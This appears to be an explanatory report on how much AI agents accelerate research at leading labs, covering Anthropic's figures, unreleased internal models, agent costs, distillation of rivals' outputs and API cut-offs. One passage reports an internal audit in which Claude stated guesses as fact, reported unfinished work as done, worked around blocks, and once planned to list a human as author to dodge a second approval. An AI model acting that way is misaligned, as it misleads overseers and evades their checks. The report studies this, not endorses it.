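
Anthropic has published the most figures, and they measure very different things. Claude's share of the code merged at the company rose from more than 80% in May 2026 to more than 90% in September. On the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August.

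None of these is a research speed-up. For a rough comparison, suppose that Claude did the 26% instantly and was no help at all with the rest. The formula in the previous section would then give

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

A larger speed-up would have to come partly from work that people still lead, with agents helping them.

Anthropic put its actual speed-up higher than that. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less sure of this than of earlier assessments, because its best internal tests were no longer keeping up with its models. A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic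 thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as an early warning. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's evaluators thought it plausible, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July.

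METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data at Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and is 1.4 when other labs' models are included. A slow spell at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

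Only some of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but other causes remain, and one employee said hiring was probably the most important. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

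That is close to the 1.8 that followed from Kwa's assumptions about code in the spring. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since one estimate starts from what engineers produce and the other from how good the models have become. A speed-up this large surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

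OpenAI said that GPT‑5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that the number of tokens used per researcher more than doubled with GPT‑5.6. That figure measures how much researchers use the agent rather than how much they learn from it, because it includes tokens spent on failed experiments.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt, AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, and the lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's top executives, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors,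 was a major factor in recent gains. An index tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it can lag behind recent changes, and DeepMind's models may have become more useful to its researchers during the autumn.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed researchers about how much AI helps them with their work. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and there were problems with how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

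METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Its reviewers also objected that Anthropic had asked about full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before then. Everyone surveyed could say that a model can't replace a researcher even while the researchers' work is getting much faster.

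People are also poor judges of their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial showed. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR's estimate for the pace of the models' improvement was a factor of about two. Both figures could be right, because a person can be 12 times faster at the tasks they give to an agent and still spend most of the week waiting for results or deciding what to do next. But a follower that asked its staff how much a bought agent helped would probably get an answer several times too high.

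### How a lab can produce far more code and only somewhat more progress

Agents make code faster to produce, so people use more of it. If researchers spend half their time coding and each project needs a fixed amount of code, the formula in the previous section implies that agents can at most double the number of projects they complete. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that, under these assumptions, code output could also at most double, unless some of the code went to waste. But Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before. If the number of projects at most doubled, each project must now contain, on average, at least four times as much code as it used to.

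Some of the extra code is surely useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But people generally skip the ideas that look least promising, so they probably learn less on average from the added experiments than from the ones they would have run anyway. Another of Kwa's readers had noticed something similar in product development, where the team could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

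The experiments also need chips. Better choice of experiments, which TasteVal measures, eases that limit more than faster coding does.

Someone still has to review the code that an agent writes. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and, later, agents. They used records of 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted the tools at different times. Both kinds of tool made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, the delay moved to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

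The firms that Chen and Stratton studied make ordinary software, where a mistake usually shows up as a fault. In AI research a mistake can look like a discovery, as it did when Epoch's two agents got lucky reruns. Checking therefore probably takes more work in an AI lab than in those firms, and a lab with few experienced researchers will sooner reach the limit of what it can check.

### The lack of measurements inside follower labs

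No published study appears to have measured how much a leader's agent speeds up research at a follower lab. The closest evidence comes from Prime Intellect, a smaller developer that has tested other companies' agents. But it measured how well they did on a set task, and an agent can excel at such tasks without helping a lab build better models sooner.

METR's figure for Anthropic is a poor estimate of what a follower would gain, since Anthropic's staff sometimes had unreleased models and could ask the people who built them for help. A follower might gain more in one respect, because much of its work is catching up with methods already known to work, and agents are better at combining known methods than at finding new ones. Epoch's result with SDPO suggests that even work with known methods needs close supervision.

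A follower could answer much of the question by doing what METR did in its November pilot. It could randomly assign its researchers to use either a bought agent or its own best agent, give them all the same task, and time how long each group takes to reach the same result.

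## What leading labs use but do not sell

A leader's own researchers have advantages that a follower does not get by buying the leader's agent. They may be using a newer model with fewer restrictions, more computing power, and a harness fitted to their own code, and they do not pay list price. A follower can make up for some of this with money and effort, but it cannot buy a model that the leader does not sell.

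### A model kept for internal use

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily, and SiliconANGLE reported that they had it write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Customers may still benefit indirectly, since Anthropic can use data generated by Model 2 to train the models it sells.

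Anthropic compared Model 2 with Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted partners. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which is on general sale, but has fewer safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, gives two measures of Model 2's lead, with very different results. On CoBench, a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead.

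CoBench tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that came up at Anthropic and have since been solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2's score was a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's to that mark.

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many benchmarks. Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. At that rate, 1.5 points is worth

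1.5 / 15.5 × 12 ≈ 1.2 months

of progress. Even this small lead is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Mythos 5 at 161.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 157.3 to 165.4.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic built CoBench. It left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which makes the differences between models look larger. Suppose Anthropic started with 100 problems and removed 40 as too easy. If Model 2 and Mythos 5 can both solve those 40, they would score about 78% and 70% on the full set, a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of 12.5.

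The two measures also test different things. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full range of general skills, because it was meant for internal work. A model with extra training in debugging could gain a lot on CoBench but very little on an index that reflects many other abilities.

Of the two older models, Mythos 5 scores higher on the index, 161.3 to 158.9, but Mythos Preview scores higher on CoBench, 54.8% to 50.3%. Either finding the causes of research problems is a fairly separate skill, or CoBench scores vary by several points through chance. In the second case, some of Model 2's lead may also be due to chance.

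CoBench probably overstates what a follower was missing. Its problems come from Anthropic's own systems, so a model trained more on the company's code could do well on them without being much better at fixing another lab's training run. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2's advantage over Fable 5 was therefore probably well below the factor of 1.8 that METR's November pilot found between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

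### How long customers wait

The release gap is easiest to date for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, according to hugobowne's summary *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, when selected partners got access. Other customers got a model of similar strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The gap was six weeks for the partners and fifteen weeks for everyone else.

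Both figures may be too high, because staff first used an unfinished version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal version from the April version, which was much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Counting from 7 April, ordinary customers waited nine weeks.

How much they missed in those weeks depended on the work. In June Anthropic repeated its test of speeding up the training of a small model, this time with every model on the same type of processor. Mythos Preview made the training code 61 times as fast. Opus 4.7, which customers could buy before Fable 5 came out, made it 51 times as fast, so a follower that wanted an agent for this kind of job was not far behind.

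The gap for Fable 5 is harder to work out. Anthropic's researchers used the underlying model extensively before its release, but the date they started does not appear to be public. After the release, the best model Anthropic's staff were known to use was also on sale, though with more limits.

With Model 2, staff again had a stronger model than ordinary customers could buy. They presumably had it by 15 July, the last date the August report covers. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, but its *System Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so in mid-August the strongest Claude model ordinary customers could buy was still Fable 5, from June.

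OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published comparable dates. OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex almost as soon as it was finished, although its team had already used early versions.

This is too little evidence to say whether release gaps are growing. They have varied from almost nothing for a finished model to several months. A lab also loses the advantage of a withheld model once it offers customers one that is as good. By October, outside researchers were testing Fable 5.1, which may already have matched Model 2. A wait of two or three months would hurt a close rival more than a distant one, which may already be further behind than that.

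### Safety delays and deliberate withholding

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for safety reasons, saying the model's skill at cyberattacks made it too dangerous for the general public. On 28 May it announced "swift progress" on safeguards and promised a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable 5 followed twelve days later. To launch sooner, Anthropic accepted safeguards that would also catch some harmless requests and planned to make them more precise afterwards.

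OpenAI had a similar problem in August, when it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Epoch was testing GPT‑6 Astra by October, so the delay was probably fairly short.

Model 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because Anthropic was not preparing it for release. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains with no intention of releasing them. Model 1, the other unreleased model in the August report, makes this easier to believe. It was about as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even internally, so a lab is not necessarily hoarding a model that it doesn't release.

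But staff used Model 2 heavily, so it had evidently become more than an experiment. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may not have sold it because it was too specialised or too dangerous, or because Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. The last is at least plausible, since Anthropic gives the same reason for limiting Fable 5's help with building frontier models.

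A leader's reason for withholding a model affects how long followers must wait for it. A safety delay can end as soon as the safeguards are ready, and the leader loses money every week until then. A leader protecting its lead would have reason to keep the model off the market until it had a better one for its own staff.

### The same model under different conditions

The leader and the follower may get different performance from the same model. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. The safeguards cover some AI development, as well as cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and acknowledged that legitimate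 work could also be rerouted.

A table of test results in R&D World (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. Fable 5 customers therefore got only 1.6 points of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. On most other tests in the table, the safeguards were rarely triggered, and Fable 5 effectively matched Mythos 5. A lab that uses its agent mainly for work on training infrastructure can expect more rerouting than one that uses it mainly for data analysis.

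Leading labs' harnesses also differ from the commercial ones, but a follower can do more about this difference. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes how its staff work with Claude. Claude reads notes from earlier sessions, hands parts of a job to other copies of itself, and can use Anthropic's code and unreleased versions of its models. In one session of roughly average value, a researcher wanted to steer a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. Claude read the existing code, built the tools for the experiment, ran it and reported the graded results.

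A follower can connect a bought model to its own code and experiments in the same way, but somebody has to build the connections and write down what experienced staff know about the systems. The follower also has to let a competitor's service read its research code. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so a follower that uses the agent on its most valuable work leaves a record of that work with a rival. Anthropic's own researchers don't have this reason to withhold work from the agent.

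Even a well-fitted harness doesn't make the agent reliable. Anthropic checked 886 day-to-day internal sessions with a nearly final version of the model. In 41, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In another 9 it worked around a block when it should have stopped. In one of these 9, Claude had saved a note telling itself to list a human as the author of its changes, because the changes then needed one approval instead of two. A permission check stopped it. The leader's researchers have to supervise their agents too, and some of the mistakes come from the same stored notes that make the harness useful.

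### When there is not enough capacity

A lab may be willing to sell a model but lack the chips to serve everyone who wants it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscribers' plans only until 22 June, after which they had to buy usage credits. Anthropic said it intended to return the model to its standard plans "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so", according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

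A shortage can also affect very large customers. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had been rationing Meta's use of Gemini models since March. Google had a possible reason to slow Meta down, because Meta trains competing models, but a chip shortage could also explain the rationing. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know whether Google also cut back comparable customers that do not build models.

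When chips are scarce, the leader can put its own researchers first. This would give them more agents per person than a follower could get, even at the same price and with the same model. But the leader would give up sales, or experiments it could have run on the same chips.

### The bill for a thousand researchers

At Fable 5's launch prices, an agent that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 each hour costs $30 an hour. Real usage varies a lot with the task, but the computing for Anthropic's April trial of research agents cost a similar $22.50 per hour of running time.

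For a lab with 1,000 researchers, the yearly bill depends mostly on how many agents each researcher keeps running.

| Agents per researcher | Running time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours a day, 250 days a year | $60 million |
| 5 | 8 hours a day, 250 days a year | $300 million |
| 1 | Around the clock, every day | $263 million |
| 10 | Around the clock, every day | $2.6 billion |

The first row comes to $60,000 per researcher, which a well-funded lab could easily justify if the agent made its staff even modestly faster. The last row comes to $2.6 million per researcher, and its total is about as much as all of Claude Code was earning per year in February 2026. Even a follower that could pay this much might find that the seller lacked the chips to supply it. Discounts for large customers would lower these figures, and agents that read more text at each step would raise them.

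The leader doesn't pay its own profit margin. If half of the list price were margin, running one agent per researcher during working hours would cost the leader $30 million a year instead of $60 million. The saving is smaller when capacity is short, because each hour of internal use then loses the leader up to the full $30 it could have charged a customer. The leader's price advantage is largest when its chips would otherwise be idle, such as at night, when fewer customers are working and its own agents can keep running experiments.

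## Using a leader's outputs as training material

A follower can use the same account to get work done and to collect training material. If Claude fixes a training script that keeps crashing, an engineer doesn't have to. If the lab also trains its own model on the record of the session, which comes at no extra charge, that model learns something about how Claude finds faults.

Using a leader's outputs in its research helps a follower work faster, which is the effect assumed in the earlier examples of leads in months. Training on those outputs improves the follower's model directly, and the follower doesn't have to discover how the leader taught its own model the same skill. A follower can therefore catch up somewhat even if agents have not made its research any faster.

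### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A lab starts with prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as several hundred thousand programming problems. It collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and throws out the bad ones. For code, it can filter the answers automatically by running tests on each one. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pretraining but on far less text. After this step, known as supervised fine-tuning, the student tends to approach similar problems the way the teacher would.

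The word once had a narrower meaning, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In their method the student copies the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training minimises

−Σ p(v) log q(v).

A customer normally sees only the token y that the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this makes the original method impossible through a leader's API. A student that learns from bought answers minimises −log q(y) instead. Averaged over very many answers, the two objectives are equivalent, but each answer carries much less information about the teacher.

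The datasets have grown much larger. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025) has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,300 per prompt. Much of the extra length is reasoning, and a student model learns more from reasoning than from an answer alone. Leading labs usually hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding Gemini's because it feared distillation.

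Labs also distil their own models, which is uncontroversial, unlike distilling a competitor's. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, MAI-Thinking-1's developers trained three specialist versions of the model, then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' worked answers.

### Between work and training material

It is often unclear whether a lab is using a leader's model to do work or to produce training material. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a lab that uses a GPT model to write training examples for a small model that only converts PDFs into clean text. The lab converts many documents with the small model, then trains a new model from scratch on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT and leaves the question open. The new model learned from the documents' words rather than GPT's, but the lab might not have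 had the documents in usable form without GPT.

Grading is at least as hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. A program can mark code or arithmetic, but for an essay or a research plan, a lab may ask a leader's model to score each attempt against a list of criteria. The lab's model is not trained on any text from the leader's model, but over thousands of scores it learns that model's standards for a good answer. If the lab's staff use the scores only to decide which version of their model is better, the leader's model is being used for evaluation rather than training. The request can be identical in both cases, so the seller may be unable to tell whether the scores are used for training.

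A leader's model can also build practice environments for reinforcement learning, each with a task, the files it needs and a program that marks the result. This is ordinary software work, much like the jobs that leading labs' post-training staff give their own agents. The student model learns only from its own attempts, but Anthropic still counts generating tens of thousands of such tasks among the aims of distillation. This makes some sense because good tasks are scarce. Lambert thinks prompts are often the hardest part of the data to get, especially prompts with environments designed for later reinforcement learning.

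Lambert wrote in May 2026 that the leaders had largely left their contract terms against building competing models unenforced.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. The company said it had traced each campaign to a lab with high confidence, partly by matching technical records to the labs' staff or infrastructure.

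The table gives Anthropic's figures for each lab. The last column applies Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against criteria, censorship-safe answers to political questions | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
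| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, coordinating tools and agents | 130 to 325 billion |

For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. By that measure, MiniMax collected enough to noticeably improve its post-training. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, collected so little that Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model and suspected it was a small team's experiment.

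The material was also cheap by the standards of a large lab. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Opus models cost half as much as Fable 5, at $25 per million tokens written. At that price, 400 billion tokens would have cost about $10 million even if Claude had written all of them. A lab with 1,000 researchers would spend six times as much in a year to run one Fable 5 agent per researcher during working hours.

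The three labs do not appear to have published replies. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs get around the limits on these services, and wants the leaders to stop them. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written in June, he complained that Anthropic had disclosed too few facts for its claims "to be fully believable", such as why it couldn't prevent the behaviour. He guesses that a complete fix would make the models less capable and so lose Anthropic business. He also objects to the phrase "distillation attack", because distillation is standard practice and the abuse lies in how the labs got the outputs.

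Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic advocates limits on chip exports to China and cites the distillation campaigns as a reason to keep them. Lambert builds open models, partly by distillation, and fears that hasty laws would hurt academics and small companies. The exchange counts are probably the most reliable part of Anthropic's account because the company can see its own traffic, though not how much of it the labs trained on or how much their models improved.

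Evidence from China supports the claim that the practice is common. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that the documents show increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American models' output.

### Musk's testimony about xAI

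American followers have distilled leaders' models too. When Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil one another. Lambert quotes the exchange, in which Savitt asked if that meant yes and Musk said "Partly". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) treated this as perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then.

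According to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026), Musk also said that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, and called it standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validation could mean only comparing answers or having another model grade them, so Musk's account blurs training and validation, the uses that are hardest to separate. In these reported answers, he did not concede that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, or say how much data it had used or for which models. His testimony is good evidence that a large American lab distilled a competitor's models, but it gives almost no indication of how much the lab gained.

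Some followers train their models on a competitor's outputs with its permission. Thinking Machines, another American lab, began fine-tuning its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi had been trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's behavior without Thinking Machines sending Anthropic any requests.

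### What the student learns

Distillation is most useful for giving a model its initial abilities. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes data from leading models as an efficient way to give a student model its first reasoning ability, especially if the lab adds the data before post-training begins. Distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it has little data of its own. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs were far ahead. A follower could collect similar prompts, have a leader's model answer them and fine-tune on the answers.

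A great deal of work remains after supervised fine-tuning. Kimi K2.5 next went through reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks. GLM-5, another Chinese model, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, then agentic work, then general use. In reinforcement learning the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A follower can't buy those attempts from a leader. Distillation therefore contributes less to a finished model now that reinforcement learning is a larger part of training, and Lambert expects its importance to keep falling.

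Training on a teacher model's answers can make a student model worse. Lambert reports that researchers have seen this with several teachers, for reasons that are hard to predict, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The OpenThoughts and Olmo teams struggled to update their recipes to use stronger teachers, and a smaller teacher often worked better. A lab with access to Claude's answers still has to test which ones help.

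A student model can also surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet, probably 3.5, overtook the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet from Opus. But Anthropic had its own training methods and full access to the teacher, so a follower with only the teacher's outputs would find this harder to repeat.

The experts disagree with Anthropic about how much distillation helps overall. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distillation is not the main driver of those labs' progress and that losing it would not hold them back massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies with plenty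 of their own data. These are informed judgements rather than measurements. To measure the effect, a lab could train two copies of the same model, one with a leader's answers and one without, and give both the same reinforcement learning.

A teacher model reached through an API, like a bought agent, runs on someone else's chips. Lambert thinks this is a large part of the attraction for Chinese labs, which have trouble getting enough chips of their own. Guyot (2026) adds in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that training on a teacher's outputs cuts some costs but does not remove the shortage.

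### Why catching up is weak evidence of faster research

A follower's benchmark scores can rise because agents sped up its research or because its model learned from a leader's answers. Suppose a follower makes 12 months of progress, at its pace before agents, in 6 months. It seems to have doubled its research pace. But if distillation supplied d of those 12 months, the lab's own research moved only

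(12 − d) / 6

times as fast as before. With d = 4 the true research speed-up is 1.33, and with d = 6 there is none at all. If Lambert is right, d is small and the error is modest. If Anthropic is right, an observer could mistake a lab that gained nothing from coding agents for one that had automated a good part of its work.

Other factors may also explain why followers' models appear close to the leaders'. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that labs with little compute find software innovations faster than labs with a lot, but notes that the former can also replicate others' innovations. Lambert says Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look somewhat closer to the leaders' than they are.

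The timing of a follower's gains may help show whether they come from distillation or from faster research. Distillation makes a student's progress depend on the teacher's releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a follower's model improves soon after each of a leader's releases, and mainly in the skills the new model is best at, distillation is a likely cause. The same release could also speed up the follower's research by providing a better agent, but those gains would probably appear later and across more skills.

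Data from inside the lab, such as how long its researchers take to complete a comparable experiment, would be better evidence of faster research. Training software is informative too, because a lab can't get an efficient training system by fine-tuning on a leader's answers. Lambert judges from Chinese labs' published research that their reinforcement learning systems are excellent. Agents may have helped write that software, but the labs could also have built it without them.

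Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, has suggested that letting some distillation continue may suit the leaders. He argues that a lab that relies on distillation to stay close may never learn the techniques it would need to get ahead. Paying for a leader's model to do research work carries less of this risk if the lab's researchers still choose the experiments and understand the code. A lab that loses its account keeps the code and answers it has already collected, but can no longer get more of either. A slowdown alone would therefore not be enough to tell whether the lab had depended on the new code or the new answers.

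## Rival labs as customers and what happened when access ended

Since June 2025, leading labs have ended access to their models, or said they would, for at least four companies that competed with them or were about to belong to a competitor. Anthropic cut off the code editor Windsurf, then OpenAI, then Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI told Cursor, another code editor, that it would end access, but later reversed the decision. Google, Microsoft and Meta limited their own employees' use of rivals' agents. The cut-offs are weak evidence of how much followers depend on leaders' tools, even though a cut-off happens on a known date, because the customers nearly always had something else to use and none published figures on how their work changed.

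### Windsurf

Windsurf's editor let programmers choose from several labs' models, and Claude was one of those it recommended. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. Anthropic then cut off nearly all the capacity Windsurf had been buying for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, with less than a week's notice. The details come from Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf issued before it became part of Cognition, another maker of coding tools.

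Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run Anthropic's models, and users could connect the editor to their own Anthropic accounts. But there wasn't enough capacity for everyone, so Windsurf removed the models for free and trial users who had no Anthropic account of their own. It also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter as a stopgap.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access. He told a conference it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. That doesn't contradict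 Kaplan, since a supplier without enough chips has to turn away some paying customers, and a company that may soon belong to a competitor is an obvious one to turn away.

The OpenAI deal fell through. Windsurf's executives and key staff went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition. On 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones they had lost. The timing fits Kaplan's main reason for cutting access, although Anthropic was also adding capacity at Amazon.

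Windsurf mainly sold tools, so the cut-off took away part of its product more than a means of doing AI research. The cut-off may have mattered more at Cursor. According to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*, Cursor's employees were already worried about depending on Anthropic after Windsurf lost access, and the launch of Claude Code, a competing product, added to the pressure. Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, told them to cancel meetings and build a model. One employee said that Cursor had at one point supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. If that is right, Anthropic helped push one of its largest customers to build its own model.

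### OpenAI before the launch of GPT‑5

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access on 29 July 2025 and told OpenAI that it had broken the terms of service, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build rival products or train rival models. Anthropic does not seem to have given OpenAI a notice period.

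Anthropic and OpenAI described OpenAI's use of Claude differently. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT‑5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI said it had used the API to measure its progress against another lab's models, not to work on its own code. WIRED's sources supported at least part of OpenAI's account. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, they said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

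Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have been running organised comparisons through the API while some of its programmers used Claude Code for their daily work. Only the daily use would have sped up research in the way assumed in the earlier examples of leads. Comparisons help a lab by showing where its model is behind. Neither company has said how many people used Claude Code or for how long.

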